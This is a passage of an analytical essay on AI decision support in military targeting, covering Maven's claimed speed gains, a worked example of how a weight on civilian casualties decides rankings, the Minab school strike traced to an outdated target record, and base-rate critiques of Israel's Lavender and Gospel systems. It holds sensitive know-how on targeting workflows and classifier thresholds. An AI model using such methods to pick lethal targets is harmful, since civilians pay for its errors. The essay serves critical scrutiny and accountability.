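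The comparison measures how much targeting work a team can complete. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell, and practice targets on a range do not test whether staff can recognise a family sheltering beside a launcher. The figure of 20 also leaves out people whose work made the cell possible, including engineers from at least 21 companies. The 2003 campaign is itself a doubtful standard for accuracy. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs were precise, but the intelligence was wrong, and Baker writes that none of the strikes killed its intended target.

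The Army says it wants to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Baker calculates that this allows 3.6 seconds per decision, or 72 seconds if 20 people divide the work and each decides alone. If two people had to review every target, each would have 36 seconds. These figures are averages, and staff could spend longer on a hard case only by making many easy decisions, such as discarding a duplicate, more quickly.

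The figures from the Iran war come from real operations, but it is harder to tell what Maven contributed to them. CSIS says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it existed. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that thousands of people gather intelligence and build target lists before a possible conflict, so staff had not found all those targets that morning. The first-day total therefore does not measure how many targets the software found, or how many anyone rechecked before that day's strikes, which hit a girls' school in Minab among other places.

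Other claims have even weaker evidence. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image-recognition models, said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. During the war, daily use of language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that the models read and write. This shows heavy use but doesn't measure how much the models helped, since a staff officer can generate many tokens by asking for the same summary in several formats.

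The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Maven moves information between people and weapons much faster and with fewer staff. The Army could test whether it also improves targeting by giving teams with and without the system the same mix of real targets, decoys and civilian sites, then comparing their mistakes.

### A moral judgement inside a ranking

Return to the launcher, and suppose two assets can destroy it. Asset A can strike in 6 minutes, with 4 expected civilian casualties. Asset B needs 20 minutes, but uses a smaller weapon and would cause 1 expected casualty. The software ranks them by a score in which lower is better:

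score = minutes + k × expected casualties

The number k is the delay, in minutes, that the designers would accept to avoid one expected casualty. A scores 6 + 4k and B scores 20 + k. A ranks first when 6 + 4k is less than 20 + k, that is, when k is below 14/3, or about 4.7. B takes 14 minutes longer than A and avoids 3 expected casualties, which is about 4.7 minutes per casualty avoided.

| Value of k | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
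|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | A |
| 3 | 18 | 23 | A |
| 5 | 26 | 25 | B |
| 10 | 46 | 30 | B |

Every row uses the same sensors, launcher and forecasts, and only the value placed on avoiding civilian casualties changes. An officer who sees "A: recommended" might take it for a purely technical finding about aircraft, but it also depends on a moral judgement that a programmer may have made months earlier.

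Leaving civilians out of the formula is still a judgement, because it has the same effect on the ranking as setting k to zero. The criteria in public demonstrations of Maven were time, distance, fuel and munitions, though the operational software may use others that the public has not seen. Staff still have to produce a collateral damage estimate, but if they produce it after the ranking, any concern it raises is an objection to a plan that already has a crew and a strike time.

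No single value of k suits every strike, because fourteen minutes matter a great deal if the launcher is about to fire on a town and very little if its crew is changing a wheel. In the second case, the duty of precautions would favour B regardless of the score. Small errors in the forecasts can also change the ranking. With k at 5, B leads by one point. If an analyst had estimated 3 casualties for A instead of 4, A would have scored 21 and ranked first.

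A designer could instead exclude every option above a fixed limit, say 3 expected casualties, before ranking the rest. That would remove A. But setting the limit is another moral judgement, and civilian harm would not affect the ranking of the remaining options. An option with 3 expected casualties in 6 minutes would rank above one with none in 7.

Some military planning software already lets users choose what to optimise. Users of ARTIV, an Air Force tool for planning airlifts, can tell it to maximise efficiency, speed or resilience (Breaking Defense, 2024), so they at least know that a choice exists. A targeting system should show the value of k, who set it and the point at which the order of the options would change.

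### Design choices on the screen

Even with good data and a sensible formula, the screen layout affects what the user notices. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think well-designed interfaces, together with training and certification, could at least partly counter automation bias. Five design choices matter particularly, and each has a drawback.

A designer must first decide whether to show one option or several. A single recommendation makes sense when a missile is seconds away and comparing alternatives would use up the time left to stop it. There is usually time to compare options for dealing with the launcher. *A military chatbot can create battle plans* describes a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an analyst asked for three courses of action and received them. Such a list is of little use if the options are minor variations on one plan.

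A better screen would list minutes and expected casualties in separate columns, so the officer could weigh them without relying on k. Software can shorten the list without making a moral judgement by removing any option that is both slower and expected to cause more casualties than another. If B is available, for example, it can remove an asset that needs 25 minutes and is expected to cause 2 casualties. The list should also include the options of waiting and not attacking. Otherwise a strike will always rank first, even when every strike on the list would be unlawful.

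Showing a confidence figure can direct an analyst's attention to doubtful detections, but the figure may also mislead, which is the argument for hiding it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such estimates "often dubious", because image-recognition software can give a wrong label with high confidence. A figure of 90% is useful only if about 90 of every 100 detections with that score are correct in terrain and weather like those where the system is being used. Where nobody has tested this, the screen should display a notice that the estimate is untested instead of a precise percentage. When time allows, the software could also withhold the figure until the analyst has recorded an independent opinion.

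The case for showing the age and source of data is stronger. Before shared systems, planners often kept target lists in separate spreadsheets, and someone with an old copy might not know that a building had moved to the no-strike list. A single database solves that problem, but it can make old information look current. A record updated a minute ago may describe a building that nobody has looked at for ten years. The screen should therefore show the dates of both the last observation and the last update. The main objection is secrecy, since some users are not allowed to know how an agency obtained its information. They could still see when the agency obtained it and whether two reports come from the same original source.

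Rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If an officer can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse, a tired officer will approve more often. Requiring a reason does discourage people from carelessly dismissing real targets, and it helps engineers see what to fix. A short menu of reasons, with room for details later, would preserve most of that benefit. The system should also keep a rejected target out of the queue unless there is new evidence, and never treat silence as approval.

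Users may need to reject an entire tool as well as a single result. Probasco found that soldiers in Scarlet Dragon switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. The soldiers had doubted the software from the start, and one told a journalist that it didn't work. They learned from experience when their doubts were justified. A unit can switch off an algorithm only if it still has the people and skills to work without it, which is harder when a targeting cell has been cut to 20 people.

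The last choice is what the system should record. Keeping only the final approval saves storage and limits the damage from a leak, and officers may speak more frankly if their every hesitation isn't logged. But an investigator needs to reconstruct what the officer could see at the time: the image, the age of the data, the options, the value of k and any dismissed warning. The record must also identify the software version. Developers revised the Scarlet Dragon system in 90-day cycles, so an investigator who enters the same data six months later may get a different recommendation.

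## Checking the data behind a target

For a planned attack, targeting software usually starts from a record written long before. If the record is wrong, faster software only means that staff attack the wrong building sooner. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. American intelligence records still listed the school as a military site.

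### How a target database works

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the main American database of places that US forces might attack. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains that the database contains thousands of locations, each with a "basic encyclopedia" (BE) number, and that one agency is responsible for keeping each entry up to date. An analyst in Washington and a planner at a distant headquarters can use the number to confirm they mean the same building, but it doesn't show when anyone last looked at that building.

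People still do much of the updating by hand. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, the central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

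When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against pictures from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. How soon they do so depends on priorities and staff. The New York Times (2026) reports that the DIA had long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, so officers may have taken longer to check records of small naval sites than most others. Targeting specialists were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, called targeting a "moribund" career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

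### What a no-strike list can and cannot do

A no-strike list records places, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies, that a force must not attack because the law of war or the force's own rules protect them. A place can lose this protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but an authorized person must then take it off the list.

The no-strike list protects only places that somebody has identified. A planner who doesn't find a building on it cannot tell whether analysts examined the building and found no reason to protect it, or never examined it. Software can easily flag any building that appears in both the list and the target database, but this won't help if analysts believe a school is a naval store, because they will have had no reason to put it on the no-strike list. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the Minab building from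 the target list if anyone had identified it there as a school.

### How a recommendation inherits old data

If 1% of the sites in a database changed use each year and nobody rechecked them for seven years, about 93.2% (0.99⁷) would still be in their original use. About 68 of every 1,000 records would be wrong. If analysts rechecked every site once a year, no more than about 10 of every 1,000 would be wrong at any time.

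The 1% is invented, and many changes would turn one kind of military building into another. But software that ranks those 1,000 sites by importance, or matches them with aircraft and missiles, doesn't reduce the 68 errors. A confidence score may not reveal them, because the software can correctly match a building to a database entry that is out of date. Exact coordinates don't help either, as the precise but misdirected strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 showed.

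The errors will probably be concentrated in the records of minor sites, because analysts revisit important sites more often. A campaign that suddenly expands to minor sites will therefore rely on the oldest records just as its staff are busiest.

### The strike on the school in Minab

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been part of the base, and American analysts had classified it accordingly, though accounts of the label differ. The Decoder says it was labelled a naval facility, while one of the Washington Post's sources said it had been identified as a factory. Another source said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did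 not know whether staff had confused it with the school.

The site's change of use was visible from above. Satellite pictures show that a wall separated the building from the base by 2016, and the Washington Post dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were now blue and pink. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

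In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who later needed it. Others reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its database entry.

The next failures came when the United States prepared for war. The DIA passed the entry to Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, with the school still labelled as a military target. Officers there used the old data to create the coordinates for the strike. They were responsible for checking the DIA's data, and many officers in several agencies should have verified it. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally have rechecked such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software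 to compare old and new pictures pixel by pixel. This seems backwards, because the tool that is best at finding small changes runs only after a person has noticed one.

Commanders could also have asked the intelligence agencies for optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder could not establish whether anyone requested it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, cites officials who said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike.

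The attack on Iran began at about 9.45 a.m. local time. A satellite picture taken at about 10.30 shows the school undamaged. The provincial governor said the missile struck at about 10.45. But Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons at the school, aged seven and eight, died, remembered arriving at about 11.20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and waiting at the door when he heard the first of three or four explosions. He gave the interview in the presence of a media organisation with government ties, and the conflict over the time remains unresolved.

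The missile almost certainly hit the building it was aimed at. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission judged that the school was the intended target point, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base.

The usual explanation, that the pictures were too old, may be incomplete. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrances and the play area had all existed for at least two years. If that date is right, an analyst could have seen the changes in the old pictures. Newer pictures would still have helped, but somebody also had to compare them with pictures from when the building was part of the base and ask whether its use had changed.

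### How many people died

Nobody has published a final count of the dead. In March the New York Times, citing Iranian officials, and the Washington Post, citing Iranian state media, reported at least 175 dead. Later that month Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the total at about 180. In September the Associated Press was still attributing the figure of 168 to Iranian state media.

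The UN mission's figure is lower, at least 156 dead according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). That fits the mission's total of 178 dead in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd. Iranian officials now say more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, puts the number of children killed at 123.

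The totals range from just over 150 to about 180. The mission's figure deserves somewhat more weight because neither government at war produced it, but it is a minimum. On any of these counts, the strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

### Was the software to blame?

Within days, critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources rejected this in March. They said the people who built the target lists had either missed changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, or failed to enter what they knew in the database. The school even appeared in Iranian business listings. Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry gave the New York Times a similar account and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site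 had probably been on a target list for years.

The history of mistaken strikes supports them. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin". In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two American attacks in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. The Belgrade and 2015 strikes happened before Project Maven began.

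A different account appeared in September. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg it had identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as failures. In the French article's headline, this becomes a claim that Palantir's AI caused the strike, but the article's summary describes excessive use of Maven only as a contributing factor.

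The officials quoted in September could draw on a much longer investigation than those quoted in March, but they were describing a document that outsiders cannot check, and "heavy reliance" could mean several things. Staff may have trusted an entry because it appeared in Maven, which would be automation bias. They may have had so many targets to process that nobody had time to open the file. Or a commander may have chosen to accept the risk, as CNN's sources suggest. Each would need a different remedy, and only the first is mainly a problem with how people use software.

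The two accounts are compatible. Removing Maven would not have corrected the record, and a planner using paper maps could have sent a missile to the same coordinates. But the Washington Post reports that during planning Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. By making it possible to attack so many places on the first day, it may have left less time to check each one. On present evidence, the main cause was a false record that nobody verified, and Maven plausibly contributed, though it is not known how much.

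The Decoder reports that targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. This would probably have caught the error behind the Minab strike. But the results would still have to reach the target database, and an analyst had found the same discrepancy in 2019 to no effect. Public maps can also be wrong, and an enemy who knew about the check could label an arms depot as a school. A flag should therefore delay the attack until someone has reviewed the site, but it should not automatically remove the site from the target list.

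There is less reason to rely on image recognition alone. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed since then, and recognising a tank is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school. Still, the figures are no evidence that software could safely have replaced the analyst who wrote the note.

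### Who is responsible for the data

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and there are good reasons to agree. Government analysts classified the building, a government agency was responsible for the entry, and only officials could give Maven access to the tool that contained the 2019 note. Few people would want a private company to change intelligence records on its own. Shanahan also put the duty on the military, saying that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

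But the supplier helps decide what users see. If its designers leave out the date of an old record, users lose a clue that might have exposed the error. If Maven showed staff the age of the Minab record and they ignored it, they are at fault, along with the commanders who set the pace. If Maven did not show the record's age, Palantir shares the fault with the officials who accepted the design.

The Washington Post's source was not sure whose job it was to update the entry, but thought it was either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. Both belong to the government, so a contract with the supplier cannot decide between them, but it can specify what the armed forces and the supplier are each responsible for. The armed forces would be responsible for the accuracy of each record and for opening their databases to one another. The supplier would be responsible for importing every date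 and note intact, showing them beside the recommendation, and warning the user when two sources conflict. Both sides would need to test the connection with deliberately outdated records before anyone used it in a war.

### What the United States has said

The American government has not directly accepted responsibility. In early March President Trump blamed Iran, and then said he would accept the inquiry's findings. In June, citing an investigation, he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. This does not answer the main criticism, that the United States was careless about the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions and was not "a blameless mistake".

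The UN mission went further in September, calling the strike a war crime. It said the failure to update the databases and confirm the target was "more than mere negligence", because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report and criticized the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission.

The Pentagon's own inquiry has taken much longer than its officials suggested. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted findings in April. In May the head of Central Command said the work was "coming to an end". A Pentagon official told CNN that the inquiry was delayed because the mistakes went back years and needed more examination. By early July, military leaders had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One of CNN's sources said this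 review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Others said Central Command had let only a few officers see the interview evidence, although commanders still planning strikes on Iran could have used it.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called in July for the findings to be published. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months. Protecting sources may justify removing some passages, but it is a weak reason to keep other targeting staff from learning which checks had failed.

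### Four checks and what they cost

Four checks could have exposed the error at Minab. The times below are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the work. The last column applies them to 1,000 targets, roughly the number American forces struck in the first 24 hours.

| Check | What it could have revealed | Time per target | Time for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dates of the last review and the image behind it | The picture was about seven years old | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
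| Compare a fresh image with an old one | A wall, new entrances and a play area | 15 minutes | 250 hours |
| Search two unlinked databases for notes | The analyst's note of 2019 | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
| Have a named officer read the results and sign | Nobody had confirmed the building's current use | 5 minutes | 83 hours |

Together the checks take about half an hour per target, or 500 hours for the whole list. Fifty analysts could finish in one ten-hour day. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" finding sites and building target lists before the war, so the extra work would have been modest. But half an hour is 25 times the 72 seconds that each member of a 20-person cell would have per decision at the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, so staff would have to do the checks before a target entered the fast queue.

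The date of the last review is the quickest detail to check and the easiest to misread. People reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so staff need to see what the reviewer confirmed and when the image was taken. Software could then hold back any target whose latest image was more than, say, a year old, so that analysts wouldn't have to spend the full half hour on every record.

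Obtaining a fresh image can take longer than examining it. A satellite must pass overhead in clear weather, and in the days before a war many others want to use it. The delay might be a few hours or several days. If the target is a rocket launcher about to move, waiting that long would often mean cancelling the attack. Delay is less of a problem for a building, which stays where it is, and the United States had decades to prepare its plans for Iran. Waiting still has a military disadvantage, because it can give the enemy time to empty the building.

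Linking the notes would save the most labour in the long run. If a search by BE number returned every comment from every tool, the ten minutes might fall to one, and the 167 hours to about 17. But the links are slow to build, as the delays to MARS show, and not every planner is allowed to read every note. A planner without access could still receive a warning that a note exists and the name of someone who can read it. Until the links exist, analysts have to search each tool separately, at least for targets close to homes, schools or clinics.

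Naming a verifier addresses the assumption, made in 1999 and perhaps again in 2026, that another agency has already checked the data. The BE system assigns each entry to an agency, but an agency can have hundreds of analysts, and it may be that none of them regards a particular building as their job. Signing takes seconds. Most of the five minutes goes on reading the evidence, and the total could rise sharply if the officer has to send doubtful cases back. The armed forces might also blame one junior officer for a record that many others neglected. The role will be a formality unless the verifier has the authority to keep an unconfirmed target off the list, even on the first day of a war.

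## Identifying targets by score

The school in Minab was in a target database before the war began. Software can also propose targets that nobody has recorded, by scoring people and places and listing those that score highest. A score can help an analyst decide where to look, but it is much weaker as proof that someone is a fighter. Software that searches a whole population can produce thousands of false positives even if it wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred.

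### From features to a list

The scores come from a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Its inputs, called features, are facts recorded as numbers or as yes or no. For a person, they might include phone contacts, changes of address and membership of a chat group. Developers give the classifier examples that people have labelled "fighter" or "not a fighter", and it adjusts the weight of each feature until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

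A made-up classifier with three features shows how such a score is calculated. Everyone starts with −5 points. Sharing a chat group with a known fighter adds 3 points, a new phone adds 1 and a recent move adds 1. The program converts the total, x, into a score between 0 and 100 with the formula 100/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Someone with none of these features scores about 1. Someone who has recently moved and has a new phone scores about 5, and someone who also shares a chat group with a known fighter scores 50.

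Officers turn the scores into a list by setting a threshold. If they list everyone above 25, they will include a fighter's brother who belongs to the family chat group and has fled the bombing, since he scores 27. Raising the threshold to 40 removes him, but it also removes any real fighter with the same three answers. Someone has to decide how many civilians it is acceptable to flag for each extra fighter found, because the software cannot determine that.

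Real classifiers can use far more features. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, draws on a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a "target machine" with hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These examples illustrate the method but do not prove that any Israeli system used those particular features.

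### Recognising a tank and inferring allegiance

A crew that destroys a tank can often confirm afterwards what it hit, but membership of an armed group is harder to confirm, especially when fighters wear no uniform. Bruun and Bo, two researchers at SIPRI, point out that developers must then build the target profile from assumptions about how the enemy behaves. The training labels also come from earlier intelligence judgements, so a high score means that someone resembles people whom analysts judged, perhaps wrongly, to be fighters.

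Buildings fall in between. A camera can show a rocket launcher in a courtyard, but a temporary command post may look like any house with many visitors. Bruun and Bo warn that software trained on too few examples of local religious or cultural life might mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity.

Maven's software, in a version now at least two years old, recognised about 60% of objects, against 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the rate fell below 30% in snow. A newer figure would need to come with the terrain, the weather and the number of false alarms, because a program that finds 60% of the tanks in a set of pictures might also label hundreds of tractors as tanks. These rates are for visible objects, so even a perfect result would not show how well software can infer a person's allegiance.

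### How a low error rate fills a list

Suppose 1,000,000 people live in a territory, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. Software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. The resulting list has 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so about 26% of the people on it are civilians. Their share is this high despite the 1% error rate because civilians greatly outnumber fighters in the population.

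The base rate, the share of fighters in the population, is 3% here. In the next table, the population and the 90% detection rate stay the same, and only the false-positive rate (the share of non-fighters whom the software flags) varies.

| False-positive rate | Fighters on the list | Others on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27,000 | 970 | 3% |
| 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
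| 5% | 27,000 | 48,500 | 64% |
| 10% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 78% |

Within a single system, officers can move along the scale only by changing the threshold, which also changes how many fighters they find. Say a strict threshold flags 60% of fighters and 0.2% of everyone else. The list then contains 18,000 fighters and 1,940 others, so about 10% of it is wrong. If commanders demand more targets and staff loosen the threshold to reach the original 90% and 1%, they add 9,000 fighters and 7,760 others. About 46% of the added names are wrong, and an average for the whole list would understate that error rate.

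The phrase "90% accurate" could describe several very different systems. It might mean that the software finds 90% of the fighters, however many civilians it also flags. It might mean that 90% of the people on the list are fighters, so a list with 27,000 fighters also has 3,000 others on it. It might mean that the software classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians correctly, in which case 78% of the list is wrong if fighters are 3% of the population. Or it might mean that the software is right about 90% of the whole population, but a program that flags nobody would be right about 97%. A system that finds 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians is right about nearly 95% of the population, yet almost two thirds of its list is wrong.

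Searching a smaller group and requiring a second source are two good ways to make the list more accurate. If independent evidence has already narrowed the search to 10,000 people, half of them fighters, a test with the same 90% and 1% rates would flag 4,500 fighters and 50 others, so about 1% of the list would be wrong. If a separate test with the same error rates had to confirm every name on the original list, 24,300 fighters and 97 others would remain.

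The second calculation works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Tests based on call records and on chat groups would probably both flag a fighter's brother by mistake. An informant who knows the family, or a captured membership roll, would be more useful as a second test, since either could be wrong for different reasons.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The best-known systems of this kind are Israeli. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets, while Lavender identifies people. According to The Conversation, Where's Daddy monitors those people and alerts the military when they return home. *ガザ攻撃における AI 意思決定支援システムの運用とその様相* (寺内, 2026), a commentary from the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, groups the three with a fourth system, Fire Factory.

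Israel had used Gospel in Gaza in 2021, but demand for targets grew sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

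Ben Daniel argues that AI made killing on this scale possible. The scale alone can't prove that, because it also depends on aircraft, bombs and targets that analysts had already prepared. But a Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, supports part of the argument. Two people familiar with the operation said that Gospel quickly refilled the army's stock of targets and allowed the campaign to continue without interruption.

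Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender rated each person from 1 to 100, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation. A source quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said the total kept changing with where the army set the threshold for a Hamas operative. Another remembered superiors shouting for more targets. Together these statements are worrying, because lowering the threshold is the easiest way to produce more targets.

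### What Lavender's 10% error rate means

Abraham's sources said that Lavender made "errors" in about 10% of cases. Abraham reports that the army approved its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The 10% therefore seems to be the share of the list that was wrong, or about 3,700 people out of 37,000. If the sample contained 400 names, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 2,600 to 4,800.

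Two other problems are probably larger than sampling error. If officers lowered the threshold after the check, the sample no longer represented the list they were using. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a person affiliated with it might have been a policeman or a clerk. A checker who counted such people as correct would report 90% accuracy even if far fewer than 90% of the sample were fighters.

In 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described an Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the army had compiled it from the groups' own internal documents. In a population of about 2.3 million, that gives a rough base rate of 2%, lower than in the invented example.

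If 33,300 of Lavender's 37,000 names were correct, it flagged 3,700 of the other 2.25 million or so people in Gaza, about one in 600. A false-positive rate that low is hard to achieve when inferring allegiance, though it is possible, particularly if the software excluded children from the start. A rate of 1% across the whole population would have put more than 22,000 civilians on the list.

The army could test the claim directly by comparing the names that Lavender flagged in 2023 with the names in the captured documents and publishing the number that match. The documents may be incomplete, so an unlisted person could still be a fighter. But the comparison would be a much better test than asking another analyst whether the same phone data looked convincing.

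### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) denies that either system chooses targets. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and says that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says Gospel suggests objects to investigate, and an analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and a commander decides whether to attack. This account, which the IDF updated on 19 October 2026, does not mention Where's Daddy.

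A database can include a score for each person, so calling Lavender a database does not settle whether it scores people. The Jewish Press (2024), relaying the Washington Post's investigation, describes Lavender as a machine learning tool that assigns a percentage. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the same investigation found that analysts vetted Gospel's recommendations before a senior officer added them to the target bank. The investigation therefore supports the critics' account of how the software works and the IDF's claim that a formal review exists.

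It is harder to establish how thorough that review was. One of Abraham's sources recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that the person was a man. Such a check would catch some errors. If half the 9,700 false positives in the invented example were women, removing them would reduce the share of false positives on the list from 26% to 15%, but would leave 4,850 civilian men on it.

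An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, answered that analysts must conduct an independent analysis, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must then approve every target (UPI, 2024). *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes a similar argument by the legal scholars Mimran and Dahan that fuller checks follow the AI step. Both replies dispute the impression that the whole process took 20 seconds, but neither gives a measured time for the identity check. The officer's words, "20 seconds for each target at this stage", allow for later reviews.

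Those later reviews could catch a misidentification only if someone checked again who the person was. A planner could spend an hour choosing a bomb and counting the neighbours without questioning the identification. The army could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how many names later reviewers removed because the person was not a fighter.

The number of civilian deaths the army allowed is also disputed. Abraham's sources said it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The IDF (2025) replied that recent reports on its early operations contained inaccuracies or lacked context.

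The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to The National (2026), one interviewee said that 20 civilian deaths "became a benchmark" and recalled an approval for 500 in an attack on one target. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the army said it had never approved a strike expected to kill close to 500 civilians, and that its directives had never automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths.

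A ceiling on civilian deaths need not mean automatic approval of strikes below it. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* refers to cases in which the IDF sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths, but says the formula was never meant to lead to automatic approval. The remaining disagreement is about how officers applied the ceiling. If they nearly always approved strikes below it, it worked as a permission regardless of the directive's wording. The approval records that would show whether they did are secret.

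### How strong the evidence is

The film rests on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, according to +972 Magazine's *NAZA* (2026). The soldiers had direct experience, and one helped to develop Lavender, but Abraham worked on both the film and the 2024 investigation, so the film is not a fully independent confirmation. The IDF objects that the witnesses are anonymous, saw mainly the early stages of targeting, and identified no strikes by date or place. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) adds that the army had not received a copy of the film and relied partly on a representative who had attended a screening.

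The objection about early stages is weaker for Lavender than for civilian deaths, because intelligence officers are well placed to know how a name got onto a list, even if they did not know what a commander later decided about the bomb. The IDF's replies mostly describe its rules, while the witnesses describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers stopped following the rules closely under pressure.

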